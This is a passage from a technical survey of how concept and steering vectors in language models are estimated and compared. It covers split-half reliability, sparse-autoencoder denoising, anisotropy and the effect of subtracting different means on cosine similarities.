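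The size of D depends on the concept and the texts. Varshney measured it for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful prompts and 256 harmless ones. Across six layers, D was 33 to 61 times s. At the layer with the largest separation, the formula gives a cosine of 0.96 with ten prompts per class.

Most concepts are probably harder to separate than this one. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two different datasets, so part of the distance probably reflects style and length. Some of the harmless prompts at first asked the model to summarise a missing passage, and fixing them lowered the separation at the three earlier layers and raised it at the three later ones.

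The noise in real activations varies across dimensions, but the formula depends mainly on the total noise, so s² can stand for the average variance per dimension. Varshney's version of the formula predicted the agreement between vectors from separate halves of the prompts to within 0.001 at all six layers. The formula would be less reliable if a few directions held most of the noise.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested more directly how the vector depends on the number of pairs, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. It computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of answers in each set, then recomputed the vector from random subsets of those pairs. For most sets, the cosine with the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These cosines are somewhat high because the subsets shared some of the reference's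 noise. Under the equal-noise model, a cosine of 0.90 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true vector. The vectors that needed the fewest pairs to get close to the reference were generally also the ones that steered the model best.

Shared noise can also make different concepts look alike. Suppose a researcher builds vectors for two concepts by subtracting the same comparison mean, with n texts in each of the three sets. If neither concept affects the activations, both vectors are pure noise, but they share the error from the comparison mean. Each vector has a squared length of 2ds²/n, of which ds²/n comes from the shared error, so their expected cosine is 0.5. A larger comparison set lowers this value. With one prompt per word and 100 baseline words, it is about 0.01.

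### The split-half test

The true vector is unknown, but researchers can use a split-half test to check whether a second sample of texts would give a similar one. The test divides the texts at random into two halves, computes a vector from each and takes the cosine between them. Averaging the cosine over, say, 100 random splits gives a stable figure. All the texts on one topic should stay in the same half, because a topic shared by both halves raises the cosine.

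Each half contains n/2 texts per class, and the errors in the two halves are independent. Under the equal-noise model, the expected agreement r is

r = 1 ÷ (1 + 4ds²/(nD²))

The vector from all the texts is more accurate than the vector from either half, and its estimated cosine with the true vector is √(2r/(1 + r)). In the example with 1,000 texts per class, the vectors from the two halves have a cosine of only r = 0.49 with each other, but the full vector has a cosine of 0.81 with the true vector.

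Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, ran this test on sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, so each half contained about 30 pairs. The models were three versions of Gemma 4 and AfroLlama. With the last token's activation and messages by native writers, the results were:

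| Language | Split-half agreement across the four models | Accuracy of a trained probe at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 | 0.967 to 1.000 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 | 0.767 to 0.867 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 | 0.625 to 0.742 |

The Yoruba vectors were barely reproducible, although trained probes still predicted sentiment better than chance. For the smallest Gemma model, the equal-noise formula implies that reaching a cosine of 0.9 with the true vector would take about 22 pairs in English and about 1,100 in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is very rough, because agreement ranged from -0.117 to 0.275 when Said and colleagues divided the topics in other ways. Yoruba words split into more tokens than English ones, but three languages are too few to show that this makes the vectors less reproducible.

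The same study computed differences of means and the weights of trained probes from each half of the texts. The two halves agreed better for differences of means in all 23 comparisons, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. For the smallest Gemma model in English, agreement was 0.858 for the difference of means and 0.516 for the probe. Probes may agree less because, with so few texts and so many dimensions, many different boundaries separate the training examples equally well. However, the comparison used the layers where differences of means had agreed best on the other ten topics, which favours that method. Said and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison at layers that suit probes.

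A reproducible vector can still represent the wrong thing. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens in AfroLlama, the Yoruba vectors at one layer agreed at 0.943, but the sentiment vector there had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a vector for message length. They therefore rejected any layer where this overlap reached 0.15. Other researchers can run the same check by sorting their texts by length, or by any other suspected confound, and computing a difference-of-means vector for it.

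Split-half agreement also gives a baseline for judging the cosine between two different vectors. If each of two concepts has an agreement of 0.5, the vectors from the full sets would have an expected cosine of only 0.67 even if the concepts had the same true direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) used split-half agreement this way to compare a vector for missed cases with one for false alarms. In the speech model, the anger vectors from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so the method hardly distinguished the two emotions. For sadness, the cosine between the two groups' vectors was 0.58 higher than the highest cosine between sadness and any other emotion.

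To test whether rounding a model's weights changes the vector, Varshney ran the same prompts, 89 per class, through the 16-bit Qwen model and through simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The refusal vector from the 8-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, and the one from the 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9647. Varshney estimated sampling noise by splitting the prompts in half and computing a vector from each half. Within the 4-bit copy, the two halves' vectors had a cosine of 0.9803 with each other. The difference between 0.9803 and 0.9647 was about three times the spread across splits, so rounding to 4 bits turned the vector by more than sampling noise would explain.

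This comparison uses identical texts for both models, which Jeong's study of emotion vectors did not, though it tests refusal instead of emotions. It suggests that much of the disagreement Jeong found between 16-bit and 8-bit models came from using different stories. But refusal is unusually well separated in this model, so weaker concepts may be more sensitive to rounding.

### Projecting out neutral variation

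Some researchers try to remove unwanted parts of a vector after computing it. The most common method assumes that directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary have little to do with emotion:

1. Record activations on a set of neutral texts, at the same layer as the vector.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these activations.
3. Keep enough of the leading directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, to account for half the variance.
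4. Subtract the vector's projection on each: v′ = v - (v · u₁)u₁ - (v · u₂)u₂ - …

In the sadness vector (2, 1.8), the 1.8 came from an excess of hospital settings. If neutral texts vary mainly by setting, along (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (2, 0), which is pure sadness. But if they vary mainly along (0.8, 0.6), which mixes sadness and setting, removing that direction leaves (-0.144, 0.192), which points away from sadness. This example exaggerates the danger because a two-dimensional space has only one direction left after the removal, but the method can remove part of the concept in any number of dimensions.

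Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this step for their emotion vectors, and later studies reused the 50% threshold. In the Gemma replication, it removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. A vector that loses 18% of its squared length has a cosine of √0.82 = 0.91 with its earlier version, so the change is moderate. The replication used newly written neutral texts because the original ones were unpublished. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used only 40 neutral stories, which can define at most 39 directions of variation, and probably not very precisely.

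There is little direct evidence that the step helps. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applied it with 250 neutral stories and tested the cleaned vectors on 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, where chance would give 12. This shows that the cleaned vectors work, but not that cleaning improved them, because the comparison is with chance rather than with the raw vectors. It is therefore worth reporting results both with and without the step.

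*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses a riskier variant. It finds the main directions of variation among the emotion differences themselves and removes them on the assumption that they are task-related. If the strongest pattern in the differences is emotional, this removes the emotional information the researcher wants.

### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

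A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The amount of each direction is called a latent. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged each latent over the positive texts and over the negative texts, and kept the k latents whose averages differed most. They set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations and took the difference of means as usual. They also added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so any noise in that part remains.

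They tested the vectors by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts per concept. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the steered model produced the intended behaviour, minus the same percentage for the unsteered model.

| Concept | Plain difference of means | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
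| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Myopic reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

Choosing the best k for each concept makes denoising look better for five of the six, but that choice uses the test results. With k fixed, the average gain is at most 3.7 percentage points, or about two prompts in 50, and at k = 5,000 there is a small loss. The method also needs an autoencoder trained for the specific model. It can reduce random noise, but it can't correct badly matched texts, because it keeps the latents that differ most between the two sets and so would keep a strong confound such as the hospital setting.

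### Modelling a concept as a cloud of vectors

A researcher can compute many vectors for one concept and study their spread. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town". For each concept they trained 1,000 probes, each on a new sample of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative descriptions, and took one vector from each probe. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with its own centre and width in each dimension) to each concept's vectors and drew new vectors from near the distribution's centre.

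The trained vectors for a concept typically had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other. The newly drawn vectors had cosines above 0.93, as expected, because they were drawn near the centre. The spread in this experiment comes from resampling the texts and retraining the probe, so it measures how uncertain the vector is. It doesn't show that a concept has several facets that one vector can't capture, which the paper suggests may be the case.

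In a steering test, the researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews. They averaged the vectors drawn from the cloud and added the average, so the test still used one vector at a time. The best joyfulness score was 2.98 for vectors from the central part of the cloud and 3.02 for a single probe trained on all the data.

Averaging a difference of means over many random resamples gives almost exactly the difference of means of the full data, so the centre of such a cloud adds nothing. The spread is still useful as an error bar. If the cosine between two concepts is 0.6 in the full data but ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 across resamples, the 0.6 is too uncertain to build an argument on.

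## Why a shared mean is subtracted

Activations from unrelated texts often have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more, and in some layers it exceeds 0.99. This happens because a model's activations cluster around a point far from the origin, so any two of them lie in much the same direction from it. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compares the cluster to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are. Centring, which means subtracting a global mean, moves the origin to the middle of the cluster.

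A difference of means already cancels this shared offset, but the offset remains when a researcher compares the plain averages for several concepts or takes the cosine between a concept vector and a new text's activation.

### How an offset raises every cosine

Write an activation as a = m + d, where m is the offset that all activations share and d is the deviation, the part specific to one text. The dot product of two activations is then

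(m + d₁) · (m + d₂) = m · m + m · d₁ + m · d₂ + d₁ · d₂

If the deviations are unrelated to each other and to the offset, the last three terms are close to zero, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. That leaves the squared length of the offset. Each activation's own squared length is the offset's squared length plus the deviation's. If both deviations have the same length, and r is that length divided by the offset's length, then

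cosine ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + r²)

Suppose the shared offset is (10, 0, 0) and two texts deviate from it by (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), so r, the ratio of deviation length to offset length, is 0.3. The activations are (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3), and their cosine is 100/109 ≈ 0.92, although the texts share only the offset. If the deviations have length 8 instead, r is 0.8 and the cosine is about 0.61. Subtracting the offset reduces the cosine to 0 in both cases.

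If the deviations are related and have a cosine of c with each other, the raw cosine is (1 + r²c) ÷ (1 + r²):

| Cosine between the deviations | Raw cosine at r = 0.3 | Raw cosine at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| -1 (opposite) | 0.83 | 0.22 |

When deviations are 0.3 times as long as the shared offset (r = 0.3), the raw cosine ranges only from 0.83 for opposite deviations to 1 for identical ones. If all deviations had the same length, this would compress the scale but keep the pairs in order. When lengths differ, an unrelated pair can have a higher raw cosine than a closely related one. For example, with an offset of length 10, two unrelated deviations of length 1 give a raw cosine of 0.99, while two deviations of length 5 with a cosine of c = 0.8 between them give 0.96.

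The offset can also distort comparisons between a new text's scores on different concepts. Suppose the offset has length 100, and two concept vectors of length one have cosines of 0.05 and -0.05 with it. The offset then adds 5 to every text's projection on the first concept and subtracts 5 from its projection on the second. A text with none of the first concept and 8 units of the second scores 5 on the first and 3 on the second, so the absent concept scores higher. The offset doesn't change how texts rank by projection on a single concept, because it shifts every text's projection by the same amount.

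### How large the offset is

The offset was already visible in word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that, in five sets of English word vectors, the average of all the vectors in a set was between a quarter and about half as long as a typical single vector. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found much larger effects inside language models by sampling 1,000 occurrences of words from a collection of sentences and measuring the average cosine between their vectors. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 at the last layer.

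Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from the other measurements. Without a correction, occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 would seem nearly identical, even if random words had a cosine of 0.99 and were therefore more alike. However, subtracting a number from the cosine only moves its zero point. At r = 0.3, two identical deviations would score 1 - 0.92 = 0.08. Subtracting the mean vector before taking the cosine also restores the scale.

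In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured the offset and the spread separately at every layer. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a sample of web text, they averaged the activations over all occurrences. The offset is the mean of these 1,000 averages, and the spread is their typical distance from that mean. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their ratios.

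| Model and layer | Offset length | Spread | Ratio r | Cosine implied by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
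| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

These ratios describe averages for whole token types. Single activations also vary with context, so they deviate further from the mean and have lower cosines with each other. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured cosines between single tokens, using 500,000 random pairs from English Wikipedia. As expected, GPT-2's average cosines of 0.640 at layer 11 and 0.885 at layer 12 were lower than the table's 0.82 and 0.92.

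*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports a higher average cosine for the same final layer. Among 2,000 random vectors from Wikipedia text, the average was 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. By the formula, the deviations would be about 5% as long as the offset. The vectors apparently represent whole sentences. If each one is an average over a sentence's tokens, the averaging shrinks the deviations, which would explain most of the gap from 0.885. An average cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what the vectors represent.

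Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from layer 6 of the small model Pythia-160m and compared the clusters' centres. The average cosine between centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring, and from 0.298 to -0.001 for DinoV2, an image model. The drop confirms that the offset caused the high average. But centring almost guarantees a value near zero, as it did for Jeong's emotion vectors, so the 0.002 is not evidence that the remaining similarities reflect meaning.

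The size of the offset varies widely between models. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) found substantial average cosines in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and much lower ones, though still above zero, in Llama-2. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares anisotropy in six recent large models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much as the next highest. It is therefore worth measuring the average cosine of random pairs at the relevant layer of one's own model before interpreting any raw cosine.

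### A few very large dimensions

Part of the offset comes from a few dimensions of each activation. Because the dot product is a sum over dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate each dimension's contribution to the average cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, one dimension out of 768 contributed 76% and the top three contributed 97%. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single dimension contributed at least 99%. That dimension had an average value of 180 in XLNet's final layer, while the other dimensions averaged about -0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

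The effect is less concentrated in GPT-2's layer 11, where the three largest contributors accounted for about 27% each. More recent models also have dimensions with unusually large values. Adler and colleagues counted the dimensions whose typical size exceeded 15 times the median in at least one layer and found 10 out of 768 in GPT-2, 25 out of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 53 out of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

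*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an even more extreme pattern. The paper uses "activation" to mean a single number in the list, not the whole list. In LLaMA2-7B, the median size of these numbers at a middle layer is 0.2, but up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short text are in the hundreds or thousands, and the largest is about 2,600. These very large numbers occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mistral-7B and some other models, they also occur at further punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "of".

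These values barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues tested the values' role by changing them at layer 2, where they first appear, and letting the model continue. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing each with its average over many passages left accuracy at 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on the values being present, but hardly on how they vary between passages. Centring should therefore be done when analysing recorded activations, and it doesn't imply that the running model would work without its offset.

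Random pairs of tokens have a high cosine only if some dimensions are large at most tokens, like the one in XLNet. Massive values at one or two tokens can't explain the high cosine, since most pairs don't include those tokens. Sun and colleagues found no overlap in LLaMA2-7B and 13B between the dimensions with massive values and those that are large at many tokens, though researchers often group the two patterns together.

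Massive values affect averages taken over tokens. A single value of 2,600 adds 26 to the average over a 100-token text and 13 to the average over a 200-token text. If the texts for a concept have 100 tokens and the comparison texts have 200, the difference of means in that dimension includes 13 units that come only from length. This could easily outweigh the concept's own effect when typical values are around 0.2. Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of the problem in models like LLaMA2-13B. In models with massive values at punctuation marks, researchers need to check the other tokens too.

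### How training could produce the offset

Other research looks for the cause in training, mostly by studying the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) summarises an early explanation, that rare and unused tokens push all the vectors away from the origin in one direction. Researchers at first described the result as a narrow cone. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts later work showing that the vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre, which had moved away from the origin.

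*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces this movement to Adam, a standard algorithm for updating model weights. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation h with each token's vector and converts the results into probabilities. Without Adam, a plain training step moves the correct token's vector towards h and every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the error in each probability. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.3 and 0.2. The steps are 0.5h, -0.3h and -0.2h, which add up to zero, so the centre doesn't move.

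Adam divides each token's gradient step by a running measure of how large that token's past gradients were. Suppose three tokens have steps of 0.5h, -0.3h and -0.2h, which sum to zero, and their running measures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. After the division, the steps are h, -h and -2h, which sum to -2h, so the mean of the token vectors moves. Over many updates, such steps can shift all the vectors in a common direction.

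This account of the vocabulary vectors is convincing, but it probably doesn't explain most of the offset in the middle layers, where researchers usually compute concept vectors. In GPT-2, the offset has length 2.4 at the input and 34.8 after one layer, so the layers must add most of it. Jorgensen and colleagues likewise found that the average cosine between random activations in GPT-2 XL starts low and grows over the first few layers.

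It is less clear why they do so. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that preceded the mean-centring paper, suggests one reason. Before each step of a layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. If that length is one, a weak feature (0, 0.5) and a strong one (0, 5) would both become (0, 1) without an offset. With an offset of (10, 0), they start as (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), and their second numbers after rescaling are 0.05 and 0.45. The offset would let the model represent how strong a feature is. The post offers this as a guess and doesn't test it.

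### What centring doesn't remove

Subtracting the mean centers the activations at the origin but doesn't change how much they vary in each direction. If they vary much more in some directions than in others, those directions still dominate the cosine similarity.

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions after centring. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 1. A typical squared length is 100 + 99 = 199, and about half of it comes from the first dimension. Two texts that are both at +10 in that dimension and otherwise unrelated have a cosine of about 100/199 = 0.50. If one is at +10 and the other at -10, the cosine is about -0.50. The average over many pairs is zero, so the standard measure of anisotropy shows none, even though each cosine depends mostly on whether the two texts have the same sign in the first dimension.

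A constant dimension raises the average cosine but contributes little to the differences between pairs, and centring removes it. To test whether the dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine also affected these differences, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted them and checked whether the same pairs of tokens still looked similar. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines without the top three dimensions accounted for only 23% of the variation in the original cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5% after deleting a single dimension. These dimensions vary a lot between tokens as well as lying far from zero, so centring alone would not fully remove their effect in those layers.

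The same researchers set individual dimensions to zero as the models ran and measured how much the predicted words changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine differed from those that most affected the predictions. A cosine can therefore depend mainly on dimensions that have little influence on the model's output.

Mu and Viswanath had addressed both problems in word vectors. They found that after subtracting the mean, a few directions still held much of the variation, and the top two largely reflected how common a word is. So their procedure also removes the leading directions, about one for every hundred dimensions. They tested it on two sets of word vectors by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity from seven datasets. The correlation improved in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average over all 14. They applied both steps together, so the gain can't be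 credited to centring alone.

The gain on word analogies was only 0.4 percentage points. Mu and Viswanath suggest the gain was small because solving an analogy already involves subtracting one word's vector from another's, which cancels much of the common part.

An average cosine near zero after subtracting the mean doesn't establish that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* cites a finding that language model representations are almost perfectly even once the mean is removed, which may hold for the vectors in that study. The variance along each direction is a better check than the average cosine. If the variance is very uneven, the researcher also needs to rescale the directions, for instance by whitening.

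### The mean-centring experiments

Jorgensen and colleagues brought centring to concept vectors in late 2023. They wanted to steer a model using only a set of texts with some property, such as fantasy stories, when there is no obvious opposite to subtract. They described each activation in the set as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction of the property, αᵢ is the amount of it in activation i, b is the offset and vᵢ is everything else. Over many activations, the vᵢ should average to about zero, which leaves αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The average activation over a sample of the model's training data should be close to b, so subtracting it leaves roughly αf. For GPT-2, that sample was 200 short web texts.

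As in the hospital example, anything else the texts share, such as being stories written by GPT-3.5, stays in the vector unless the subtracted mean contains it too. In the LessWrong post, subtracting the general centre from the mean of sports stories gave a vector close to words like "swirling" and "clenched". Subtracting the average over stories of several genres instead gave a vector close to "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

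To see what the vectors represent, the researchers compared them with the vectors GPT-2 XL uses to predict each token. They used 200 stories in each of three genres and listed the five tokens with the highest dot products at layer 29 of 48. Some tokens are parts of words.

| Vector | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
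| Average minus training mean | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The plain averages produced the same five words for all three genres, because the offset dominated each average. At layer 1, the plain averages gave different words for different genres, which fits the small offset in GPT-2 XL's earliest layers. The layer labels may not be fully reliable, because the LessWrong post gives a centred fantasy list beginning "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel" for layer 29, while the paper's appendix gives the same list for layer 1. Both versions show the contrast between centred and uncentred vectors.

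Centred vectors should also steer better than plain averages. A text's activation already contains the offset, so adding a plain average at full strength doubles it. After the next layer rescales the result, the text's own deviation is only about half as large relative to the offset as before. In one experiment, researchers added a vector built from affectionate texts while GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments. The continuations were less toxic with the centred vector than with either the plain average or a vector made by subtracting "Hate" from "Love".

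The clearest numbers come from GPT-J-6B on six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, changing present tense to past and singular to plural, naming a country's capital, and translating English into French. For each task, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that contained worked examples. They added this average to the activation at the last token of a prompt with no examples, such as "England:", and checked whether the model gave the right answer ("London"). At layer 15, average accuracy was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% when the shared mean was subtracted from it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating, and the other four tasks improved only slightly.

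Centring improved accuracy at most layers but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues found no sign that changes in anisotropy from layer to layer predicted how much it helped, though the gains should be largest where activations are most anisotropic if the offset alone explains them. They left the question open.

These are also steering results, so they are only indirect evidence about reading concepts by cosine. The geometric argument is stronger for that purpose, and many researchers now centre routinely. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) use Lindsey's baseline words to centre each word's activation in Gemma 3, arguing that the shared component would otherwise dominate the cosines. For images, they subtract the average activation for a plain grey picture.

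## Which mean to subtract, and how it changes the similarities

Subtracting a mean from a set of activations leaves the distances between them unchanged but changes their cosine similarities. Two researchers with identical activations can therefore disagree about whether joy and fear are similar, unrelated or opposite, just because they subtracted different means. There are four common choices:

- The grand mean is the average across the concepts in the study. Subtracting it shows how a concept differs from the others on the list.
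- The neutral mean is the average over texts or words chosen to lack the concepts. Subtracting it shows what a concept adds to neutral text.
- The corpus mean is the average over a broad sample of ordinary text. Subtracting it shows how texts with the concept differ from ordinary ones.
- Group means are separate averages for each language, type of input or kind of prompt. Subtracting them shows how a text differs from others in its own group.

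### Joy and fear with different means

Suppose each activation has three numbers: a shared offset, an amount of joy and an amount of fear. The average activation is (10, 2, 0) for joyful texts, (10, 0, 2) for fearful texts and (10, 0, 0) for neutral texts. In a corpus where 10% of texts are joyful, 10% are fearful and the rest are neutral, the average activation is (10, 0.2, 0.2).

| Mean subtracted | Joy | Fear | Cosine |
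|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 2, 0) | (10, 0, 2) | 0.96 |
| Neutral mean (10, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Corpus mean (10, 0.2, 0.2) | (0, 1.8, -0.2) | (0, -0.2, 1.8) | -0.22 |
| Grand mean (10, 1, 1) | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) | -1 |

With only two concepts, the grand mean is the midpoint between them, so subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions and have a cosine of -1. This happens even with near-synonyms like joy and delight. A negative cosine after subtracting the grand mean therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two concepts are opposites. In this example they are independent, and a text can express both.

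A text with both emotions would have the activation (10, 2, 2). Subtracting the grand mean gives (0, 1, 1) for this text and (0, -1, -1) for a neutral text. Both results have a cosine of 0 with both concept vectors, so cosines measured from the grand mean are the same for a text with both emotions as for a text with neither. Measured from the neutral mean, the mixed text has a cosine of 0.71 with each emotion.

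Some results don't depend on which mean the researcher subtracts. The difference between joy and fear is (0, 2, -2) whichever single mean is used. Maps made with principal component analysis, such as those that show emotions in a circle, also stay the same, because the method itself subtracts the grand mean.

### Why centred vectors sum to zero

The -1 in the example is a special case of a rule for any number of concepts. Let c₁, …, c_K be the vectors for K concepts after subtracting their own grand mean.

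1. The vectors add up to zero, because deviations from an average always do.
2. The squared length of their sum is therefore also zero. It equals the sum of their squared lengths plus the dot products of all ordered pairs.
3. If every vector has length L, the squared lengths add up to KL². There are K(K - 1) ordered pairs, so their dot products add up to K(K - 1)L² times the average cosine.
4. Setting the total to zero gives an average cosine of exactly -1/(K - 1).

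If the vectors have equal lengths after the mean is subtracted, the average cosine between pairs is -1 for two concepts, -0.14 for eight and -0.006 for 171. If the lengths are unequal, the average can be higher but not lower. When K vectors are rescaled to length one, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K - 1) × (average cosine). This can't be negative, so the average can't be below -1/(K - 1). It can be above that because the rescaled vectors need not add up to zero. With neutral text as a third concept alongside joy and fear, the three cosines are -0.80, -0.32 and -0.32, and their average of -0.48 is just above the minimum of -0.5.

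This is why the average cosine, which Jeong used to choose a layer, is a poor measure of how well a model separates concepts. Four vectors spaced as evenly as possible all have cosines of -1/3 with each other. If they instead form two identical pairs pointing in opposite directions, two of the six cosines are 1 and four are -1. The average is still -1/3, even though the vectors no longer distinguish the two concepts in each pair.

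Abrahao (2026) proves the rule in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and uses it to withdraw an earlier claim that language models space categories of words evenly. The evidence for that claim was an average cosine similarity near -1/(K - 1), but centring produces that value for any vectors of similar length.

Abrahao recommends looking at the spread of the cosines instead. The spread would distinguish the two arrangements of four vectors, but it isn't enough by itself. Pure noise vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so after centring they also have cosines close to -1/(K - 1) with very little spread. A split-half test can rule out the possibility that the vectors are just noise.

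### Adding a word to the list changes every vector

Suppose a researcher studies joy, fear and anger, whose vectors relative to neutral text are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the grand mean gives each pair a cosine similarity of -0.5. If the researcher then adds "terror" and "dread", which the model represents the same way as fear, the grand mean moves from (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) to (0.4, 1.2, 0.4).

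| Pair | Cosine with three words | Cosine with five words | Cosine from the neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and anger | -0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Joy and fear | -0.50 | -0.72 | 0 |
| Fear and anger | -0.50 | -0.72 | 0 |

Joy and anger now seem unrelated instead of opposed because both have less fear than the average. The model has not changed, but the joy vector has turned by about 16 degrees.

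Comparing each concept with the average of all the others has the same problem. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does this for eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The resulting vectors point in the same directions as those from subtracting the grand mean, so adding four synonyms for anger would change the direction of every vector.

Adding one word to a long list, such as the 171 emotions in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, would hardly move the mean. But if a long list contains many words for sadness and few for joy, its mean still lies closer to sadness. One remedy is to average near-synonyms first and count each cluster once. In the example, this restores the original cosines of -0.5. Subtracting a neutral mean instead avoids the dependence on the list.

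### Choosing neutral and ordinary texts

When the mean comes from neutral texts, those texts need the same format as the concept texts, so that subtracting the mean removes the effect of the format. Their activations should also come from the same token positions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) places each concept word in the sentence "Here is a word:" and averages over the word's own tokens. It does the same for 99 baseline words and subtracts their average, separately for each layer and each version of the model.

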